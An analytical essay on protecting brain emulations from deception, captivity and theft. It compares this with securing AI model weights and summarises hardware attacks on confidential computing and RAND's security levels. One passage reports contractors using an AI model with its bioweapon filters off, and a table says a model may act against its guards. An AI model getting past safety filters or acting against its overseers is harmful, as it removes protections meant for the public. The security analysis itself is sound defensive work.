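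The attack first needs a recording of the wearer saying or hearing known digits, which a malicious app could request during setup. The software also has to detect when somebody is speaking, and it found 77% of those moments in continuous recordings. If its errors were independent, it would get a whole four-digit PIN right about 60% of the time if given the timing of each digit, but only about 20% of the time if it had to find the digits itself.

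Brain implants can pick up some silent speech. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with severe speech impairments who had electrodes in the brain area that controls movement. When two of them imagined saying sentences, software with a 125,000-word vocabulary got 26% to 54% of the words wrong. The software also detected rising numbers as participants silently counted shapes, although nobody had told them to count in words. When participants thought freely, most of the software's output was gibberish.

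An emulation can take only limited reassurance from that failure, because Kunz and colleagues had at most a few hundred electrodes per person, whereas a host could record every simulated neuron. An attacker would still need software to interpret the recordings, but might be able to keep them until the software improved. Bagley and colleagues point to a study that identified more than 50 kinds of mental process in brain scans that other researchers had archived for unrelated purposes. A careful host would therefore delete records of brain activity as soon as it no longer needed them.

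An attacker who could interpret an emulation's neural activity while it was running might detect its first doubts about a false scene and correct the scene. Kunz and colleagues tested a lock that kept their system from decoding inner speech until the user silently said a keyword, which it detected with 98.75% accuracy. Such a lock protects people from accidental disclosure, but a hostile host could switch it off.

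### The clock

An attacker who controlled the clock could make old information look new. *PQ-Neurolink*, a design for securing brain-computer interfaces, covers attackers who replay, reorder or delay signals as well as those who forge them. A replayed message is genuine, so a signature alone would not expose it. If an attacker replayed last month's instruction to transfer money, the emulation might obey it again. The standard remedy is to number or date each message and reject any that arrive twice or too late, which requires a clock that the attacker can't change.

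An attacker who controlled the clock could also hide a long pause. An emulation that believed it was still June would not know that it had missed a court hearing in September. The attacker could instead falsely tell it that 80 years had passed and that everyone it loved was dead.

Pausing would also make other deceptions easier. Yang and colleagues' forged conversations arrived about half a second late, which people tolerated. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that delay as more than eight minutes. But a human attacker who controlled the host could pause the emulation while preparing each reply, so that it experienced no delay.

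To check the date, an emulation could send a random number to a trusted outside organisation and ask it to sign the number together with the current time. A valid reply would show that the date was no earlier than the signed time. The date could still be much later, because a captor could collect the reply, pause the emulation for a year and then deliver it. The reply to a second request would reveal the delay if the captor let both messages through.

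### Could an emulation tell from inside?

Virtual-reality experiments probably understate how long an emulation might stay deceived, because participants can take off the headset, while an emulation has no other surroundings to return to. In some ways, though, deceiving an emulation would be harder. The experiments mostly had to fool sight and hearing for less than an hour. An attacker might also have to fake balance, smell and the feeling of a heartbeat, and keep the world consistent for months.

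During a long captivity, an emulation would have time to look for mistakes in the simulation by revisiting places, repeating measurements or asking visitors difficult questions. But finding one would not always help, because the captor could correct it and restart the emulation from a snapshot taken before the discovery. Such tests can expose a poor simulation, but finding no mistakes does not show that the setting is real.

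In an online discussion of how emulated people might protect themselves, one commenter proposed that they use outside evidence, refusing to run unless they could read and write to a public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers keep. The computers add entries in batches called blocks. In a "proof of work" system, they have to solve a puzzle by trial and error to add each block. Every block includes a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who changes an old entry has to solve all the later puzzles again.

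Under this proposal, an emulation would regularly post its name and a fingerprint of its current state, then refuse to continue until the network had added many more blocks. It could use the blocks to tell how fast it was running compared with the outside world. It would also refuse to continue if it found too many posts by other copies of itself.

Suppose an emulation posts a message that nobody could have predicted and then sees 100 blocks added after it. Either the public network or the captor must have solved the puzzles for those blocks after the emulation chose its message.

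A captor could forge the blocks, but doing so would take a lot of computing power. Bitcoin, the best-known blockchain, adds a block about every ten minutes. A captor with 1% of the Bitcoin network's computing power would need about 1,000 minutes per block, or 69 days for 100 blocks. An emulation that ran the whole time would notice the slow pace. But the captor could pause the emulation between blocks and put false timestamps on them, so that it experienced only the expected 17 hours.

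The captor could also show the emulation an old copy of the blockchain. For example, a captor in 2090 could hide every block added since 2060 and forge replacements. The puzzles for the forged blocks would be only as hard as they were in 2060. If the cost of computing had halved every two years since then, solving them would cost about 33,000 times less. The emulation could tell from the last genuine block that the year was at least 2060, but it would have no way to tell how much later it was.

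A captor could avoid having to forge blocks by replaying an earlier run. The captor would first run the emulation with real access to the blockchain and record everything it received. If restarted from the same snapshot with exactly the same inputs, the emulation would presumably post the same message, which the recorded blocks would already contain. Truly random numbers could make the message differ between runs, but they would reach the emulation through the host, which could record and replay them too.

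The trick would stop working soon after the captor changed what the emulation saw, because its next message would differ from the one in the first run and would need new blocks. If the captor then connected the emulation to the real blockchain, it would find posts from the first run that it did not remember making. Frequent posting would limit how long each deception could last without new blocks.

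The commenter suspected that "proof of stake" would work better. In this kind of blockchain, people who own the network's currency approve new blocks with their secret keys instead of solving puzzles. This would make it harder for a captor with little computing power to forge blocks. But decades later, the captor might be able to buy old keys from people who had since sold their currency, and use them to sign a false history for an emulation restored from that period.

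A captor could show an emulation the real blockchain while still faking its office, colleagues and phone calls. People could post news on the blockchain, which would make it harder to give different emulations different histories, but the news could still be false. Being able to write to the blockchain might be more valuable to an emulation than learning the date from it, because a captive with genuine access could post a public call for help.

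The most serious problem is that the emulation has to check the blocks. Checking one by hand would take a person more than a day, so the emulation would need a computer, and a captor who controlled its surroundings could make that computer display any result. The commenter avoids this problem by assuming that emulations control their own environments and have computers they can trust. Those protections alone would stop many of the attacks above. The blockchain could then help an emulation detect rewinding and unauthorized copies, but it can't provide the trustworthy computer the scheme needs.

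### Agreeing to be deceived

Hanson expects some emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they could not distinguish from reality at the time. An employer might use one to see whether a worker would accept a bribe. Because emulations would suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happened, Hanson thinks they would be especially loyal and reliable at those times.

This habit could protect against some attackers. A stolen emulation that took its kidnapping for a loyalty test might refuse to reveal its employer's secrets. But a captor could exploit the same suspicion by posing as the employer and claiming that the captivity was an exercise the emulation had agreed to. The emulation could also mistake a real emergency for a test and fail to call for help.

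Agreeing to such simulations would also make it harder for an emulation to recognise an attack. Wang and colleagues' participants explained away strange events as part of the study, and an emulation that had agreed to secret tests would have a better reason to do so. To reduce the risk, the emulation could set a maximum length for each test in advance and tell a trusted person outside the limit, so that they could raise the alarm if it did not return on time. Anyone relying on the emulation's signature could also be required to confirm with that person that it had not signed during a test.

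## How far must an emulation trust the machines it runs on?

To check the date or a signature, an emulation would need a computer that its host could not tamper with, but the host would probably own every computer the emulation could reach. Chip makers already sell a partial remedy in processors designed to keep a customer's program private from the company running the server. How far an emulation could rely on these processors depends on who controls the hardware and software it runs on.

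### The layers below the program

| Layer | Its job | What control of it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Holds the mind file and snapshots | Deleting them, swapping in an older snapshot, or copying them (readable only if unencrypted) |
| Scheduler | Shares out processor time | Pausing or slowing the emulation |
| Hypervisor or operating system | Manages memory and keeps programs apart | Reading, copying, pausing or altering the emulation |
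| Firmware | Starts and configures the machine before the operating system loads | Switching off protections that the software above relies on |
| Chip | Carries out every instruction | Reading or altering anything, with little chance that software would notice |
| Power | Keeps the machine running | Stopping the emulation, which loses everything since its last snapshot |
| Operator | Owns the building and employs the staff | All of the above, plus attaching new hardware |

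A human emulation would probably run on thousands of machines at once, which would make it easier for an attacker to stop than to read. The brain-sized simulation by Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 supercomputer nodes, so each node handled about 19 million neurons. An attacker who controlled one node would see only about 0.02% of the brain. But neurons on different nodes exchange signals, so the machines have to stay synchronized, and pausing one would hold up all the others.

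### Updates that remove protection

Even an honest operator depends on suppliers, who can change a machine long after selling it. In June 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* that a firmware update from the chip maker AMD had silently switched off memory encryption on consumer Ryzen processors. This feature stops someone with physical access to the memory chips from reading their contents. It still worked on the professional versions, and AMD would not explain the change. Days later, AMD promised to restore the feature in July, citing "valuable community feedback" (Roach, 2026, *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*).

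This was a manufacturer's decision about desktop chips and involved no break-in. A computer works just as well without memory encryption, so a host that installed a similar update might not realise that its emulations had lost a protection. It would be safer to install each update on a spare machine and check that every protection still works before moving any emulation onto it.

An attacker able to install their own updates could do more damage. MiTAC Computing's *Security Center* lists a flaw, reported by Google researchers in 2025, that could have caused protected programs on AMD servers to lose their protection. To address it, AMD released an update that helps stop attackers from loading malicious microcode (the chip's internal instructions). Refusing all updates would therefore also be dangerous, because it would leave known flaws unfixed.

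### How trusted hardware is meant to shut out the operator

Confidential computing is the industry's name for hardware that protects a program from the machine's own operator. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. If the hypervisor tries to read that memory, it gets only encrypted bytes, according to AMD's description of its server version, SEV-SNP. Intel's equivalent is TDX.

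Encryption alone would not tell outsiders whether they were dealing with a protected machine or an imitation. For that they need attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about which software it is running. Suppose that trustees hold the key to an encrypted mind file and a hosting company wants to start the emulation. It might work like this:

1. The company loads the emulator software, and the chip calculates a fingerprint of it.
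2. The chip puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The trustees check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the version they approved.
4. If both are right, they send the mind file's key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine.

The company would supply the electricity and processor time without ever holding the key. Splitting a key among trustees protects a file only until somebody has to run it, but this arrangement would also protect the emulation while it runs. The trustees would also know how often anyone had started the emulation, since each start would need their help.

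The design deliberately leaves some powers with the operator. In a presentation on SEV-SNP, Singh says that the technology does not protect availability, because the hypervisor still controls scheduling and resources. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, compare four commercial designs and find that none aims to stop the host from denying service to the program. An operator could therefore pause, slow or delete an emulation even if the hardware worked perfectly. The operator could also feed the emulation false sensory input if the body and environment simulators ran outside the protected machine.

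A host might also learn from how a protected program uses memory. AMD's *TDXRay*, a notice about outside research on Intel's design, describes tools that let a host trace which parts of memory a protected machine uses, though not what they contain. Such traces could be unusually revealing for a brain emulation. At 9 bytes per synapse and 5,000 outgoing synapses per neuron, each neuron's list of connections would fill about 11 standard blocks of memory. A host that saw the emulator look up those blocks could infer that the neuron had just fired. Tracing billions of neurons would slow the machine enormously, but a host that controlled the emulation's clock could hide the delay.

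AMD considers such tracing a known problem that SEV-SNP was never meant to solve, and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secret data. An emulator could follow that advice by looking up every synapse at every step, whether or not a signal had arrived, but it would lose the hundredfold saving from skipping inactive synapses.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers demonstrated three attacks on confidential computing, using cheap devices placed between a server's processor and its memory. The devices for the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Both attacks worked on an older type of memory, while the third, TEE.fail, worked on the type in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000,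 and that they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts.

TEE.fail exploits the way these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory location identically. An eavesdropper who can't decrypt the data can still recognise when a value reappears and gradually work out what it is. Chuang and colleagues used this to extract an Intel machine's secret attestation key, although Intel's checks rated the machine fully up to date.

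One stolen attestation key is enough to sign false reports for other machines. A thief who wanted a particular mind could buy a genuine server, extract its attestation key, and use it to vouch for an unprotected computer. The trustees would check the report, find a valid signature and the right fingerprint, and send the thief the mind file's key.

A later attack changes what a protected program finds in memory. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 of parts that makes a server silently discard new data, so the processor keeps using the old data. They compare the encrypted memory to "a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates", because the processor can't tell an old entry from a current one. They used the device to forge attestation reports on Intel's system. In principle, an attacker could also stop an emulation from forming a memory by discarding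 the right updates, although finding those updates among trillions of synapses would be very hard.

DDRop requires brief physical access to the server once, after which the attacker can do the rest through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get that access as an insider at the data centre, by tampering with parts during delivery, or through a government order.

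In November 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich published Mior, an attack on AMD servers that needs no such device on the memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that it requires control of the hypervisor, the firmware and an add-on such as a graphics card, all of which a hosting company normally has. The researchers interfered with the machine while it set up its protections, which let them read and change a protected program's memory. They succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious program's attestation report describe a harmless one.

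AMD's design is supposed to withstand hostile firmware, so the company is fixing Mior. It planned to send server makers the necessary platform firmware in December, at least 18 days after the news report. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience almost 50 years in 18 days.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that attacks that tamper with the memory hardware are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another physical attack that AMD chose to mitigate although it fell outside the company's threat model.

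Some of the weakness comes from a trade-off between security and memory size. According to Chuang and colleagues, an earlier Intel design had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up some guarantees to reach a terabyte. Storing the synapse strengths of a human brain would take about a petabyte, or roughly 1,000 machines with a terabyte each. With the older limit it would take about two million, so an emulation could not easily go back to the safer design. Intel has told the researchers that it can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update.

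### When the attacker owns the building

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company. The company's technicians would have to tamper with a server unnoticed, and the company would lose many customers if they were caught. An emulation faces a worse problem if its host is dishonest, because the host owns the building and can open any server and take as long as it likes.

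Trusted hardware would still be worth using. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but makes attacks from the host more difficult. It would probably stop a curious administrator or an intruder with a stolen password. A determined owner of the machine would need specialist skill to defeat it, but the equipment costs less than a laptop.

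*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes that users must trust the place where the machine is located, which ordinary attestation doesn't identify. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on "diversion" attacks, in which a customer verifies a legitimate server but ends up sending encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attacks.

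Some services now check a machine's location or accept only processors they know to be in secure buildings. Trustees could do the same for an emulation by inspecting the servers, recording which chips are in them and refusing to send the key anywhere else. That would stop a thief with a forged report from an unknown machine. It would also give attackers a reason to bribe the inspectors, and the trustees would need to know that nobody had opened the servers since the last visit.

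Homomorphic encryption would let the host run the emulation without ever decrypting it, though the host could still stop it. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021) explores this approach. The technique typically slows programs by a factor of thousands or more. At a thousandfold slowdown, one day for the emulation would take almost three years.

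### When the intruder has a warrant

A host that keeps out criminals may still have to obey a court. In their 2009 Black Hat talk, Rad and Arlen pointed out that American law set a lower standard for warrants to obtain stored communications than for warrants to intercept communications in transit. A paused emulation would be a stored file, so if courts applied the same distinction, the police might find it easier to get a warrant to seize the whole emulation than to intercept one of its calls.

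The US Constitution also protects people from having to testify against themselves, although Rad and Arlen warned that this protection does not apply at the border. A company storing a mind file could not refuse to hand over the key on those grounds, because the right belongs to the person under suspicion. It is less clear whether a court would treat starting the emulation and questioning it as forcing a witness to speak or as searching a document. Rad and Arlen raised a simpler version of this problem when they asked whether the contents of an electronic organiser were memories or "personal notes and effects".

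They advised people to keep their data at home, encrypt it, avoid giving anyone a reason to look closely, and store it where it would be difficult to subpoena. They also suggested launching a private data-storage satellite, presumably as a joke. Early emulations could not run at home, because they would need some of the world's largest computers. But their trustees could live in different countries. If opening a mind file took three of five trustees and no country had more than two, no single government could compel enough of them to cooperate, though a government could still seize the machines while the emulation was running.

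Keeping governments out completely would also be dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that society must be able to monitor even privately owned computers, because somebody could secretly imprison, copy or murder a digital mind inside one. Confidential computing could make such abuse harder to detect, because a thief might run a stolen emulation on rented protected machines that the cloud company cannot look inside.

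Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending in a digital inspector that has full access to the machine, reports any crime and then discards its memory of everything else. Its code could be public so that all sides could check it. The weak point is the full access, because a corrupt official could replace the inspector with an altered version that copies every mind it visits. The host would therefore need a reliable way to tell which version had arrived. Attestation is the obvious tool for this, but it has all the weaknesses described above.

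### Would competing hosts be safer than one?

If hardware can't remove the need to trust a host, an emulation might at least avoid depending on only one. Chomanski starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if the first lacks something they need to flourish, can get it only from the second, and the second is free to withhold it.

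Chomanski treats this as a matter of degree. Someone is less vulnerable to a supplier if more independent suppliers can provide what they need, if they need it less, or if the supplier has less freedom to refuse. An emulation can do little to reduce its need for computing power, because it can't live without it. It would be extremely vulnerable to the only company able to run it, but much less so if ten companies could run it and its contract with that company imposed heavy penalties for stopping it.

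The usual answer would be a regulator that licenses hosts, monitors them and punishes abuse. Chomanski objects that regulators are ordinary people, who may be selfish or ignorant. He cites studies that found investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. Sandberg suggests that the law should protect the hardware an emulation runs on or let the emulation own it, and that tamper-resistant machines might help. Chomanski makes the same objection here, because people would still have to put those protections in place and enforce them.

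Chomanski proposes that emulations earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, switching if an agency fails. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete for their taxes. The agencies would have a financial reason to look for mistreated emulations, since each would be a potential customer. They might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use.

The evidence for this is thin. The child protection studies suggest that one kind of central oversight has had disappointing results, but they don't show that a market would do better. Chomanski calls his proposals schematic. They also assume that emulations have money to spend. If Hanson is right that competition could push wages down almost to the cost of running the computers they use, many emulations would have little left to pay for protection.

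A hostile host could stop an emulation from leaving by refusing to send its latest snapshot, or by keeping it in place and simulating a successful move. Outside trustees could solve part of this by regularly collecting encrypted snapshots and starting the emulation elsewhere if it stopped responding. But the old host might still be running the original. The trustees would then have rescued one copy while another remained captive, and both would remember asking for help.

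The objection to Chomanski that each extra host is another place where an emulation could be stolen is only partly right. Competition requires other hosts to be available, but the emulation doesn't have to run on all of them at once. It could run on one host and keep encrypted backups with several others that don't have the key. The danger comes from moving, because an emulation that moved to a new host ten times would have given eleven companies a chance to copy it, and none of them could prove that it hadn't kept a copy. Over a very long life, even a small risk at each host would add up.

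Competition also works much better against faults that customers can see. An emulation would notice frequent stoppages or high prices and could switch hosts. It might never find out that it had been secretly copied, so a host that spent less on security could offer lower prices and attract more customers. Outside audits would help, provided the hosts did not choose the auditors.

The benefit of having many hosts also depends on how independent they are. TEE.fail and DDRop both worked on Intel and AMD systems, so ten companies could share a weakness even if they bought different chips. Bostrom and Shulman expect that attacks on digital minds may often exploit shared flaws to hit many targets at once, and that a few rare disasters may cause a large part of the total harm.

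Chomanski's argument is therefore stronger for availability than for confidentiality. Having several possible hosts makes it harder for any one of them to threaten to switch an emulation off, but it does little to prevent secret copying and can make it more likely. A sensible compromise might be one main host and one reserve, both inspected in advance, with encrypted snapshots stored elsewhere and the keys held by trustees who run no computers themselves. If emulations feared mind theft more than the end of a single copy, as Hanson expects, they would probably want fewer hosts than Chomanski's argument suggests.

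## How does protecting a mind compare with protecting AI model weights?

AI companies already guard model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training, because they are expensive to produce and would be useful to anyone who copied them. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the finished weights could avoid that expense and run the model for less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief would also need to know the model's basic design, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

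Someone who stole a model's weights would also escape the maker's control. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief could run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. A stolen mind file would give a thief similar freedom, so AI companies' experience is probably the best available guide to protecting one.

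### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted the 38 ways to steal weights that they collected into nine classes. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing or guessing logins, exploiting flaws in the login system, and going around the main defences, for example by finding a forgotten copy. The other five are physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, human sources such as bribed employees, attacks specific to AI systems, and access to networks or signals that seem out of reach.

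Attackers have already used most of these methods against real targets, and some are cheap. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer costs about $180. Disconnecting a network from the internet also protects it less than one might expect. One expert told RAND that disconnected classified networks had about 300 unintended communications a year.

The report then matches five levels of security to five levels of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

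| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | A second proof of identity at login, access logs, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, security tests by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
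| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, eight independent layers |

A layer counts as independent if it should still hold when all the others have failed. RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the last two. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

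Level 3 looks like the minimum for any mind file, because level 2 does not account for insiders, who appear to have been behind the leak of UK Biobank's health data. The mind file of a foreign minister or a weapons designer would need level 5, because an intelligence service might make stealing it a priority.

### Better attackers, and more to protect

RAND's experts estimated what attackers could do in 2024, and AI has since made software attacks much easier. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports a claim by Senator Mark Warner, who cited the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during tests. This account is second-hand, and the NSA declined to comment. More than 100 security experts and executives told the government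 that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, attackers could also use other models.

Attackers also appear to be using AI tools. In December 2026, US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies with an AI tool called Artex, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI.

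Defenders can use similar models to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. A leading AI company can afford this work more easily than a small firm storing the minds of a few hundred dead clients.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal the ideas behind AI models and defines another five levels of protection for them. These ideas are harder to isolate than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people, and an employee can give one away in a brief conversation. Emulation would make this problem worse. An AI researcher's scan would put much of their unwritten knowledge in a single file, and a rival who could run it might get the emulated researcher to explain that knowledge.

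### What the companies do, and whether it is enough

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced a stricter security standard, with more than 100 controls, meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic says that two people must authorize access to the model weights and that employees' computers run only approved software. It has also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until an intruder would have great difficulty copying the weights before somebody noticed.

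Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends similar precautions. Programs that use the weights should reach them only through a narrow interface, and the company should monitor that interface for attempts to copy the weights. The paper describes a plan for securing future systems and does not claim that Google has reached a particular security level.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured adding confidential computing, which is hardware protection meant to keep a program private from the machine's operator. RAND specified that the hardware must also resist physical attacks, which the versions for AI chips did not do in 2024. The later attacks on Intel and AMD servers show why that condition matters.

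Outside assessments suggest that the leading AI companies could not keep out a determined state. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two unnamed people placed both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says the same report placed both below level 3.

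Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but Anthropic's own account supports the main conclusion. Faisal reports that in August the company said its safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer could meet a standard that included these threats. Since RAND's level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, even Anthropic's stated aims may fall slightly short of it.

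RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of the weights of models that were among the best of their time: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of hackers stealing a leading company's most advanced weights from its own systems. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because state hackers often stay hidden for years and officials told RAND that most of these hackers' major operations never become public.

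An attacker may be able to misuse a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the gap the same day. Nobody took any weights. Similarly, a contractor with unauthorized access to a running emulation could question or threaten it without copying the mind file.

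### The speed limit on theft

A limit on outgoing traffic can protect a large file even after an intruder has defeated every other defence. The owner can build the limit into the hardware, for example with a cable that can't carry data any faster, so that an intruder can't remove it by hacking the software.

Suppose the limit is 10 megabits (1.25 megabytes) per second, roughly enough for a high-definition video call. A terabyte would take about nine days to leave, and a petabyte would take about 25 years.

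| What the thief sends out | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| One-terabyte AI model, heavily compressed | 63 gigabytes | 14 hours |
| The same model, uncompressed | 1 terabyte | 9 days |
| Mind file, low estimate | 0.39 petabytes | 10 years |
| One petabyte of any data | 1 petabyte | 25 years |
| Mind file, middle estimate | 6 petabytes | 150 years |

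AI companies can't rely on size alone to protect a model's weights, because a thief could compress them. Each weight often takes up 16 bits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka suggesting that a thief could probably reduce this to about one bit. The compression would damage the model, but the thief could repair some of the damage with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests making weights harder to compress and adding hidden marks that would help identify a stolen copy.

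Compression should help a thief less with a mind than with model weights. Even if a 6-petabyte mind file were shrunk by the same factor of 16, copying it would take almost ten years at this speed. The thief would also have trouble repairing the damage from compression, since no public collection of data contains one person's private memories. A thief who already had an older snapshot could save far more time by copying only the changes since then.

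The limit doesn't protect the keys. An intruder who already had an encrypted copy of the mind file would need only the 32-byte key to open it. RAND makes a similar point about attacks that pick up a computer's electrical signals or sounds. Many experts consider these attacks too slow to steal all the weights, but they can reveal a key.

Insiders can also bypass the network by carrying data out on drives. A one-terabyte model fits on a single portable drive, so RAND recommends banning phones, laptops and USB sticks near the weights at level 4 and above. A mind file would need many drives, but an employee who smuggled out one 30-terabyte drive every day would move data nearly 280 times faster than the 10-megabit link. Besides banning such devices, a host would have to count its drives and search people as they left. Its administrators might be able to raise the link's speed limit, so changing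 it should require somebody from outside the company.

For level 4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves in a year to a small share of the weights' size, perhaps 5%, although it wants more research on the right figure. At 5%, copying out the whole file uncompressed would take 20 years, whatever its size. That is long enough to protect an AI model, which will probably be obsolete well before then. But a person scanned at 60 might have hoped to run for centuries, and many of their secrets would still be worth stealing after 20 years. A mind's host would therefore need a much stricter percentage. It could work within one, because 5% of a 6-petabyte file per year allows about 76 megabits per second, several times more than one emulation at human speed is likely to need for calls.

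Backups are harder to fit under the bandwidth limit, because protection against ransomware requires recent snapshots stored off-site. If one synapse record in a thousand changed each day, each day's changes would total 6 terabytes and take eight weeks to send over a 10-megabit link. The host would have to send encrypted drives by guarded courier or open a faster link for backups, and a thief might use either to steal data.

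### Copying from the outputs

A rival can sometimes copy an AI model without access to the file containing its weights. In distillation, the rival asks the model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. In extraction, the rival tries to calculate the weights from the model's outputs. RAND reports that researchers recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. Its experts disagreed about whether anybody could extract a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

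Companies already seem to be using distillation on a large scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six firms based in China of using it to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The same month, Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of trying to replicate Claude, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Limiting total traffic does little to stop distillation, because distillation uses the answers that the company means to send out. The main defences are to limit how much each customer can ask and to look for suspicious patterns across accounts.

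Somebody could try the same with an emulated worker. An emulation that spoke 100 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 12 million words in a working year. That might be enough to train an existing AI model to imitate its manner and do some of its routine work. But the model could learn only what the emulation had expressed. Distillation therefore threatens an emulation's private memories much less than its income, and perhaps its reputation if someone passed the imitation off as the real person. A living writer with a large body of published work faces the same problem.

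### Two kinds of asset

Traffic limits protect a mind file better than model weights because the mind file is larger, and distillation is less of a danger to it. Most other differences make a mind harder to protect.

| | AI model weights | Mind file or emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Terabytes | Probably petabytes |
| Machines needed to run one copy | One or a few servers | At first, thousands of machines at one of very few sites |
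| Loss of value with age | Fast, as newer models overtake it | Slow for memories and confidences, faster for professional skills |
| Replaceability | The company can train another model | Nobody can repeat the scan if it destroyed the brain |
| Who suffers from a theft | The company, and the public if criminals misuse the model | The person, each copy that can feel, and people whose secrets they know |
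| Who holds the keys | The company that owns the weights | A host or trustees, whose interests may differ from the person's |
| Can it report trouble? | Perhaps, but it may also act against its guards | Only while it is running and the host lets the message out |
| Can others imitate it from its outputs? | Yes, at least in part | Perhaps its skills and manner, but not memories it has never expressed |

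A stolen AI model becomes less harmful over time as other people catch up. Once the public has an equally capable model, the theft gives criminals little they could not get anyway. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is narrowing its gap with the United States. Public releases would not make a stolen mind harmless in the same way.

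RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once its weights are public. A mind would still need protection after a leak, because later snapshots would contain memories that the thief did not have, and an attacker could still alter or delete the legitimate running emulation.

How an owner should handle keys depends partly on whether the file can be replaced. RAND recommends that, at level 5, nobody be able to recover a lost key by an alternative route, because a thief could use that route too. A company that lost the only key to its model weights could train the model again for another few hundred million dollars, but losing the only key to a mind file could be fatal. RAND's report covers only theft, not integrity or availability, so even a perfect score on its scale would not show that a mind was safe from tampering or deletion.

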